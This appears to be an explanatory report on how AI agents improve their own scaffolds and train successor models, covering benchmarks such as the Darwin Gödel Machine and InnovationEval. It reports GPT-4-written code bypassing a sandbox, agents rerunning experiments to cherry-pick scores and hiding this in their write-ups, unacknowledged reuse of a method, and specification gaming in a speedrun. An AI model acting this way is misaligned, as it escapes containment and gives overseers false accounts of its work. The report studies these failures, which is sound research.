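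Missing data can be as much of an obstacle as missing code. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which covers 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences, an agent has to find the new data it needs to check them. An agent trying to re-create its own system would face the same problem on a much larger scale, because developers rarely publish their full training data.

The agent would have one advantage over an outsider because it could produce training examples itself. Developers already train small models on the output of large ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its R1 model, and two of the resulting models were among the 32 systems in the second Fudan study. The method transfers many abilities with little compute, but it normally starts from another pre-trained model, and the result is often weaker than the model that produced the examples.

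### More workers without an upgrade

A company that runs more copies has more workers, even if no copy is better than the original. The chips that trained a model can run it afterwards. In the example above, producing one token takes about two operations per weight, a third of what training on that token takes. If the 10,000 chips that trained the model in 72 days generated text as efficiently as they trained, they could run about 170,000 sessions at once, each writing 50 tokens a second. Chips are less efficient at generating text, so the real number would be lower. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects that the training clusters of about 2027 can be reused to run millions of instances.

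Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, explain how the research group Epoch AI estimated the number of agents the world's AI chips could run. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI used projected shipments of this memory from 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many advanced chips could be made, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. It counted each continuously running session of a model as one agent. Many sessions can share a single loaded set of weights, so these agents would not all be separate copies in the sense of the Fudan studies.

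Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated that the chips under consideration could run about 30 to 170 million agents using leading models. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, about 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee, so these agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 700 million people. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

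These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Delays in building data centres could keep chips idle, and Li and Bye doubt whether there will be enough demand for so many agents. The chips also belong to many companies, which need some of them for training. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* earlier estimated that OpenAI alone could deploy about 7 million, but noted that AI systems still could not do many tasks that human workers do. Hours of work are therefore a poor measure of how much research a population of agents would complete.

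The number of agents can grow faster than the computing power that runs them. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that inference capacity grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

Extra workers help most when a job divides into independent parts. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the limit. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence and N workers share the rest equally, the job goes faster by a factor of

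1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

When a tenth of the work is sequential, ten workers finish about 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish about 9.2 times as fast, and even a million finish less than ten times as fast. In agent A's project, 200 copies with enough chips could run all 200 small tests at once, but the full training run would still take six weeks.

Faster thinking can shorten some of the sequential work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. A chain of reasoning that takes one person 50 weeks would take one such copy a week, and the other copies could not shorten it further.

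Copies can also make repeated attempts at the same problem. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten copies have an 89% chance of at least one success. This is useful only if someone can tell which answer is right. Copies of one model are also not fully independent, because they have learned the same things and tend to make the same mistakes. A million identical copies therefore lack much of the variety that Hall's case for a community of AIs relied on. A company could restore some of it by giving the copies different roles and information, or by mixing in models with different training.

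## Agents that rewrite their own code

The scaffold is the easiest part of an agent to change. Since 2023, researchers have built agents that edit their own scaffolds while the model's weights stay fixed. Several are named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that would change itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile.

### Proof before every change

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a program with two parts. One part acts in the world, for example by controlling a robot, and collects rewards. The other searches for proofs about the program itself, starting from axioms that describe the program's hardware, code, environment, and rewards, along with the rules of logic and probability.

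The machine's goal is a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect during the rest of its life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

where r is the reward at each step, t is the present, T is the end of the machine's life and E means the expected value. The proof searcher writes possible changes to the program together with attempted proofs. It may make a change only after proving that

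u(make this change now) > u(carry on with the present code).

The change can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. Keeping the present code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better change the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls a change that passes the test globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. The left-hand side also includes the effect on later changes, so an edit that brought a quick reward but damaged the machine's ability to improve could fail the test. The machine could even replace its utility function, but only if the new one was better as measured by the old one.

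Some of these proofs might be short. Suppose a change doubles the speed of one routine in the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install. The machine only has to prove that utility is higher with the change than without it, so it does not have to calculate either value.

The machine has to ignore other useful changes because their value cannot be proved at all. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much about such cases either.

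The time needed to find a proof is a more practical obstacle. In Schmidhuber's initial design, the searcher tries small programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the time equal to its probability. A program of l instructions, chosen from K kinds, has probability K⁻ˡ. With 10 kinds of instruction, a program 20 instructions long gets 10⁻²⁰ of the time, so the searcher would take about three trillion years to reach a proof that the program could write in one second. The machine may speed up its search, but it first has to prove that the speed-up is useful.

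Language models make proof even harder. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool for running tests to a coding agent. The tool may help an agent built on one model but confuse an agent built on another. To prove that it helps, researchers would have to deduce how a model with billions of weights will respond to it on tasks that nobody has yet set. They can instead try the tool on a few dozen tasks, which is feasible but gives a less certain answer.

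### Tests in place of proofs

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, applied this idea to a short program that improves other programs. Their improver takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks GPT-4 for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve. They scored each new improver I by the average quality of the solutions it produced on n tasks:

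û(I) = (1/n) × [u₁(I) + u₂(I) + … + uₙ(I)],

where uᵢ(I) is the score of its solution to task i. The improver from one round writes the improver for the next.

In the main task, a program has to predict the labels of ten-bit strings. Each label shows whether a secret subset of the string's bits contains an odd number of ones, but some of the example labels it learns from are wrong. The improvers from the first three rounds beat the original on fresh examples, on average over five runs. Some new improvers kept several promising attempts and developed each further. Others combined parts of different attempts, or made bold changes at first and more cautious ones later.

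The researchers also tested an improver from the fourth round on five tasks it had not been developed on. It beat the original on all five. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a logic problem called 3-SAT, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations.

The same loop failed with weaker models. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, the average score fell, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often proposed sensible strategies but wrote faulty code for them. A faulty improver then produced the next one, so errors could accumulate.

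Some changes can also score well on tests even though no one could prove they are improvements. One new program returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of more than 1,000%. The researchers also had GPT-4 write 10,000 new improvers, and 0.42% of these contained code to bypass a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted programs. GPT-4's comments in the code typically gave efficiency as the reason. Adding a warning to the original code did not reduce the rate.

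STOP changes a single short program. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, let an agent change all of its code in the computer's memory while it was running. The agent can read its code, test its current method on sample problems, replace any part of the code, or start another round. In their notation

(π(t+1), I(t+1)) = I(t)(π(t), I(t), r(t), g),

where π is the method for solving tasks, I the procedure that makes the changes, r the latest score and g the goal. The procedure I appears on both sides because it rewrites itself along with π.

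With GPT-3.5 answering the questions, Gödel Agent scored 64.2% on a multilingual mathematics test, compared with 53.4% for an earlier system in which a fixed agent designs other agents, and 28.0% for step-by-step prompting. On three other tests, Gödel Agent led the earlier system by only 0.3 to 1.5 points.

This freedom also let the agent damage itself. Yin and colleagues ran 100 trials on the mathematics test, and performance dropped temporarily in 92 of them. Four trials stopped unexpectedly, typically after the agent had broken its own improvement procedure. Fourteen ended with a worse method than they started with.

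### Coding agents that edit their own codebase

STOP and Gödel Agent were not general coding agents. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, started with an agent that could open files, run commands and delegate work to sub-agents. Its scaffold is a software project, so editing that scaffold is the kind of work the agent already does. In each round, the best version so far studies the results of all earlier versions, chooses an improvement and writes it into the code. The new version then takes a set of tests, which give it the score

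U = 0.5 × (share of tasks solved) + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds).

Cost and time count only up to those limits, and an attempt that runs out of time loses half its score. Under this formula, cutting the cost of a task from $2 to $1 is worth as much as solving another 5% of the tasks.

The main experiment ran for 15 rounds and cost about $7,000. The tests included 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in public Python projects. The agent's success rate on these tasks rose from 17% to 53%. At first the agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, but it soon wrote itself tools for smaller edits. In round nine it added a tool that finds where a program defines a given name.

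Progress was uneven. The agent solved 47% of the SWE-bench tasks after round 9, 27% after round 13 and 53% after round 14. With only 50 tasks, some of this variation is noise. The five-minute limit may have lowered the starting score by cutting off tasks that the model could already solve. Much of the early gain came from faster editing, so some of the improvement may have come from finishing those tasks in time.

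Robeyns and colleagues also found that early ideas shaped later ones. For example, if an early version focused on storing open files in memory, later versions tended to propose variations of that idea.

### An archive of earlier versions

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues makes it easier to escape from a poor early idea. It keeps every version that can still edit code, and almost any of them can become the parent of a new one. The loop is:

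```
archive = {starting agent, with its score}

repeat 80 times:
    parent = random choice from archive, favouring agents
             with high scores and few children
    idea   = one improvement, proposed by a model that has
             read the records of the parent's failed attempts
    child  = parent's edited copy of its own code
    score  = share of benchmark tasks that child solves
    if child can still edit code:
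        add child and score to archive

return the agent in archive with the highest score
```

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is its number of working children. Suppose the archive holds three agents. One solves 50% of the tasks and has four children, one solves 40% and has none, and one solves 20% and has none. Their chances are about 24%, 65% and 11%. The best agent is not the favourite because the program has already explored many changes to it, and even the weakest has some chance.

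A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a failed task and proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent then makes that change to its own code, producing a child. Each child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. Children that pass attempt 50 more, and on SWE-bench the most promising children attempt another 140. This avoids spending money on detailed tests of broken agents.

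Zhang and colleagues tested the system on SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench Verified, the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. This was comparable to the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had checked, but below the best commercial agents. On the full Polyglot benchmark, with o3-mini solving the tasks, their success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

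The final SWE-bench agent could view selected lines of a file and replace specific text. It also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose among them. Two of its ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. The Polyglot figures in this table come from 50 tasks used in the search, which partly explains why the best score is higher than on the full benchmark.

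| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full system. Most of the improvement therefore came from trying many edits, testing them and building on the results, which did not require agents to get better at editing. The other 11 points are evidence that the edited agents were also better at editing. The share of new agents that could still edit code supports this too, since it was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit.

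The evidence is not decisive because the budgets differed. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while each of the main comparison runs cost about $10,000. Three full runs on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7%, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference there.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is good at programming tasks will also be good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by correlating each agent's score with the best result among its descendants (1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none). For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For the Self-Improving Coding Agent, it was 0.44 and 0.27, respectively.

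Their own system therefore judges an agent by its family, which they call a clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It divides the number of tests the family has passed by the number it has taken. Suppose agent P passes 12 of 20 tests, but its two children pass 4 of 20 each. The family has passed 20 of 60, or 33%. Agent Q passes 9 of 20, but its children pass 13 and 14, so its family has passed 36 of 60, or 60%. Q looks like the better parent, although P itself has the higher score. This measure had a correlation of 0.78 with descendants' best results on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, after the researchers excluded the test results most closely tied to those outcomes.

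A family's results on only a few tests may reflect good or bad luck. The Huxley-Gödel Machine accounts for this with Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options of uncertain value. For each family, it draws a random success rate from the range that the results so far make plausible, then picks the family with the highest draw. The range starts wide, so a family with a poor start still gets chances, and it narrows as results accumulate, until the better family is nearly always picked. As the budget runs out, the program narrows all the ranges to concentrate on the strongest families.

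The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing from editing. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each working child a whole block of tests at once, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses one agent and one task at a time, so an agent that keeps failing soon stops using up the testing budget. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, which allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

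Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent and 800 tests:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Computing time | Polyglot | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 hours |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 hours | 27.1% | 2,385 hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 hours | 30.5% | 347 hours |

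The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses much less computing time than the Darwin Gödel Machine, though part of the saving comes from running edits and tests in parallel. Its advantage in final scores is less certain, because it solved only two more of the 60 SWE-bench tasks.

In a longer run with 8,000 tests, an agent using GPT-5 mini improved from 53.2% to 61.4% on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The researchers then tried it on tasks from another version of the benchmark that it had not seen during the search. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. This roughly matched SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, which solved 39.6% using the same model.

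A theorem connects the system to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. If only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use no resources and every edit uses the same amount, then knowing the true value of each family would be enough to make the Gödel machine's decisions. The real system only estimates that value, and the theorem does not show how close the estimate is.

### Improvement without test scores

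Testing uses the most resources in these systems, since testing 100 agents on 60 tasks each takes 6,000 attempts. Several groups tried to reduce the resources needed in 2026. The SIFT system has a language model compare and rank proposed edits so that fewer need testing. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) removes task scores from the self-improvement loop altogether.

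The ELITE system reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a particular weakness. For each improvement, it builds a separate version from the same parent agent. Automatic checks reject versions that do not run or that lack a necessary function, but they do not measure how well a version solves tasks. A model then reads the surviving versions, looks for changes that complement or conflict with each other, and combines a compatible selection into one new agent. If the new agent fails a stricter set of checks, ELITE keeps the parent.

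In one case, one version could read a command's complete output, and another reported whether the command had succeeded. ELITE kept both features, whereas a system that picked a single version would have lost one.

Ren, Rong and colleagues compared ELITE with the two earlier systems on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. All three used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the same starting agent, which solved 60.0% of the tasks.

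| System | Tasks solved | Task attempts during the search | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 810 | 43.2 hours | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 800 | 15.7 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 0 | 4.9 hours | $8 |

The two earlier systems used results from these 60 tasks to guide their search, so their scores partly reflect practice on the test. ELITE received no results from these tasks. On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which none of the systems had used, ELITE's agent scored 73.3%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 65.3% and the Darwin Gödel Machine's 63.3%. The starting agent scored 64.0%.

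Without the automatic checks, the final agents averaged 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly below the starting agent. However, the checks cannot detect a version that runs properly but solves fewer tasks. When the researchers later tested the successive agents from one run, they found that performance had fallen twice.

Reading the code can therefore replace much of the testing, at least for a fairly simple scaffold whose weaknesses a good programmer can see. ELITE's results do not show that this would work where even experts cannot predict which changes will help.

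### What the agents cannot change

Each system leaves some of the improvement process outside the agent's control.

| System | What can change | What decides whether to keep a change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All of its software | A proof of higher utility | The hardware's basic rules |
| STOP | The improver program | Average score on sample tasks | Model, tasks and scoring |
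| Gödel Agent | Its method and its improvement procedure | The agent, using its test scores | Model, goal and source of scores |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | The scaffold | Success, cost and time | Model, scoring and rule for choosing the parent |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The scaffold | Whether the child can still edit code; scores then guide the choice of parent | Models, tests, archive and rule for choosing the parent |
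| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The scaffold | Results of the whole family | Models, tests and search rules |
| ELITE | The scaffold | A model's reading of the code, then automatic checks | Model, checks and the cycle of proposing and combining |

In the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, the agent writes the edits to its own code, so part of the improver changes from one generation to the next. The rest of the improver, which chooses parents and sets the tests, stays as the researchers wrote it. A later system, Hyperagents, also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

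A fixed test prevents an agent from raising its score by changing the test instead of improving itself. But it also limits what the search can find, because selecting agents for their scores on bug fixes does not reward skills that bug fixes don't need, such as designing an experiment. The systems also stop learning from a benchmark once they solve nearly all of it.

### The ceiling set by a fixed model

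A scaffold can get more out of a model by making repeated attempts and picking out a correct one, but this does not help if the model has no chance of solving the task. A scaffold can also give the model abilities that it lacks on its own. Gödel Agent made six failed attempts to improve how it used a language model to play the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. It then wrote an ordinary search program instead, which solved every puzzle. When Yin and colleagues had it keep improving its use of the language model, it did no better than a published method for exploring several lines of reasoning. An agent can therefore solve problems that its model cannot solve by reasoning alone, but the model still has to come up with the program and write it correctly.

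The Self-Improving Coding Agent had little room to improve on difficult mathematics and science questions, and several rounds of changes to its scaffold barely helped. One of the models it used, o3-mini, scored 87% on the mathematics test and 79% on the science test by itself, while the whole agent averaged only 76%. The main agent often just passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

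Changing the model can matter more than a long search for a better scaffold. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its agent's score with o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7% over 80 rounds of search. The unmodified starting agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the scaffold from the search added only 1.3 points to that. Similarly, ELITE raised its agent's score with Alibaba's Qwen-3.7-Plus from 33.3% to 45.6% on SWE-bench Pro, still well below the 60.0% that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored before any improvement.

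Scaffold changes can still help better models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's final scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench from 19.0% to 59.5%, although the search that produced it had used an older model. In November 2026, Ren, Rong and colleagues applied ELITE to an established agent built on Claude Opus 5.5, and the agent's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 83.3%.

These gains can shrink quickly as obvious weaknesses disappear. In one ELITE run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the first successful update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added five points. The 100% limit on scores also left less room for later gains. Zhang and colleagues expect further progress to require more efficient use of computing power and models that reason better. They also suggest letting agents rewrite their training code and update the model itself, which they left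 out because it would take a great deal of computing power and make the system much more complex.

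## Training a stronger successor

A better scaffold leaves the model itself unchanged. To get past that limit, an agent would have to train a new model, as its developers do. The work consists of at least six jobs:

- Choosing ideas: deciding which changes to the model's design, data or training method are worth testing.
- Preparing data: collecting, filtering and generating the text and tasks that the model will learn from.
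- Writing training code: programming the run and making it fast enough to afford.
- Running and monitoring training: starting the job on the chips, watching for faults and fixing them.
- Post-training: turning the pre-trained model into a useful one by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- Evaluation: finding out whether a new model or method is really better.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* breaks AI R&D into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. Rating the tasks separately is useful because an agent can be good at one part of a job and poor at another.

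### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

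The kind of task affected success more than its length did. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. One likely reason is that monitoring mostly means reading logs and recognising familiar faults, while serving code has to be fast as well as correct, and a change that works in a small test can fail under heavy use.

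These rates don't show what share of the research agents could take over. If staff delegate harder tasks as agents improve, the rise since March understates the progress. But an agent working alone would have no colleague to finish the 54% of half-day tasks that it couldn't complete. Agents are also expensive, with some researchers using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

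### Writing faster training code

Anthropic has repeatedly given its models a small training program and asked them to make it run faster. In May 2025, a Claude model made the program about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, a newer model made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it about 4 times as fast.

An agent could not expect a 52-fold speedup of its own training, because specialists have spent years removing waste from the code that trains leading models. A program that nobody has tuned has much more waste to remove. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a study by the AI company Prime Intellect, which runs a similar test, notes that Anthropic's version uses ordinary processors instead of AI chips.

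The human figure also reflects a single day's work, and people find much larger speedups when they have more time. In a public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun, 36 contributors cut the time needed to train a small language model from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, a 31-fold speedup.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot experiment to measure how much working time a newer model saves people. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours speeding up a fine-tuning script with the help of either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, so the newer model made people about 1.8 times as fast. This ratio is far smaller than those in Anthropic's test, but it is closer to what a developer would gain from a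 better assistant on one engineering job.

### A week of unsupervised experiments

Prime Intellect's own test covers more of the research process. It uses a version of the nanoGPT speedrun in which an agent tries to get a model with 124 million weights to a given prediction error in as few training steps as possible. The agent may change the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights after each batch of errors), the training schedule and the starting values of the weights.

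Prime Intellect ran 153 attempts with 18 models. Each agent had eight H200 chips and no internet access, and some worked for more than a week. The agents started from a training script that needed 3,290 steps to reach a target error. They knew that a better method existed, but not what it was. The human record was 2,600 steps. To claim a record, an agent had to train its version eight times from random starting points that it could not change, and the average error had to be below the target by a margin that chance alone would produce about one time in a thousand.

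| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Time to best result | Share of the gap to the human record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8.1% |

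Fable 5 removed 280 steps on its first day and another 284 over the following week. The table shows each model's best result, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three attempts and continued the most promising one.

None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method, and the changes that worked all resembled published ones. Most models thought of the same changes but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models abandoned an idea after a single run or mistook their own programming errors for evidence against it. Grok 4.5, for example, twice gave up a useful technique because it had implemented the scaling wrongly.

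Stronger models repeated borderline tests and kept small gains that were not yet conclusive. They also retried changes that had failed earlier, since these could help once the rest of the recipe was different. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that worked, it tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. One late retest saved 31 steps.

Agents had done better against people in an earlier round. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990. The two agents in that experiment used about 10,000 training runs. Prime Intellect suspected that they had relied too heavily on other contestants' published proposals, so it cut off internet access in the later study. By then people had passed the agent's result, with a record of 2,600 steps.

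### Post-training a smaller model

In PostTrainBench, an agent gets a small pre-trained model, one H100 chip, internet access and a fixed time to raise the model's score on a given benchmark. It gets no starter code or training data, so it must find or generate examples, write the training program, choose the settings and check the results. These tasks cover most of the six jobs on a small scale.

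In one of the most striking results, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma 3 4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, to score 89% on a test of function calling, in which a model selects a software command and fills in its details. Google's own post-trained version scored 67%, but Google needed a model that could do many things, while the agent could concentrate on one test. Agents had not yet matched the broad post-training done by teams of specialists.

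Newer models are better at this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which announced GPT-5.6 Sol in July, reports that Sol scored 50.3% on a shortened version of the benchmark, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5.5. On an internal test of finding faults in research systems, Sol scored 68.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 50.0%.

At the launch, OpenAI said that Sol had also post-trained Luna, the smallest model in the same family. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The researcher told Sol to find the right training configurations, pick suitable chips, launch the training script and verify that everything was running correctly, and Sol did this on its own.

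People had already made most of the difficult choices. Jason Liu of OpenAI later explained that most of the configuration came from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol had to adapt it to a smaller model and run the job. He estimated that this would otherwise have taken two researchers perhaps two extra weeks. That is a substantial saving, but Sol did not have to devise a way of post-training models, and its work belongs mainly to the fourth job on the list, running and monitoring training.

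It is also unclear how much this run contributed to the Luna that OpenAI released. The LessWrong post *Better Call Sol the Workhorse* reproduces an exchange in which Nikola Jurkovic asked OpenAI to confirm his narrower understanding that Sol had made small changes to a scheduling file and started a run in a controlled environment, outside Luna's actual post-training. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the models does not mention Sol's contribution.

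The episode is therefore good evidence that an agent can carry out a multi-step training job from brief instructions. But finishing a run does not show that the resulting model was as good as one that staff would have trained.

### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the results of Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can invent a training method. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They asked agents that had never seen the SDPO paper to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one.

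GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO, but it also made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time and left out gains that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seemed to come from copying methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

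Both agents presented their work as more successful than it was. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training jobs and kept the best scores, which can make a useless method look good. If scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true level on average. The agents' reasoning showed that they understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and for only some of the measures, while Sol left them out altogether.

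An agent that reports its results this way is a poor evaluator of its own successors. In the Prime Intellect study, by contrast, an independent AI monitor found no cheating in hundreds of reports. The study's rules made it hard to fish for good results, because the agents could not choose the random starting points or the number of runs that counted.

While the researchers were finishing the study, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but abandoned it after several negative results. Neither model matched the original paper's results, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

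The test is limited because it measures agents against one successful paper, and few human researchers would produce an equally good method on demand in 3,000 chip-hours. Fable 5 may also have been at a disadvantage because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had restricted its abilities in advanced AI research. Fable 5 still came first in Prime Intellect's study.

Another case suggests that agents can sometimes contribute ideas of their own. In a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, Fable cut the best known time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds by finding a way to shrink the images. However, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that people had to separate this real gain from others Fable had obtained by gaming the rules.

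### Answering an open research question

InnovationEval gave agents a score to raise, but much research has no such score, and the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. To test agents on this kind of research, Kirgis and colleagues, who include researchers at Princeton University and AISI, took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent worked on each question without access to the paper, and one or more of those researchers then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission. Kirgis's group, which runs a project called CRUX, calls this a shadow evaluation.

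One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data have changed too much for a model that makes predictions from tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 to spend on model use, separate credits for chips and full access to the web. People intervened in three ways during the runs: they repaired a fault in the scaffold, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked for a more readable draft.

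The agents handled all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly every technical problem. For example, when four rented machines kept crashing, an agent traced the fault to a missing system folder.

The human experts nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They criticised the choice of data, the lack of a new contribution and the dense writing. One agent had tested a few signals from inside the table model, found that they did not work and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "huge leap".

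Both experts found the agents' early ideas reasonable and similar to their own first approaches, but the agents dismissed them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours to explore but settled on one approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and did not look for a seventh, although it had more than four days left. Kirgis and colleagues cite a separate post-training experiment, by a group called AI Village, in which poor choice of data was also a main failing.

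The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and across about fifteen rounds their own review program never recommended acceptance. The reviews included many of the experts' objections but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents treated every complaint as equally important. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Since both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

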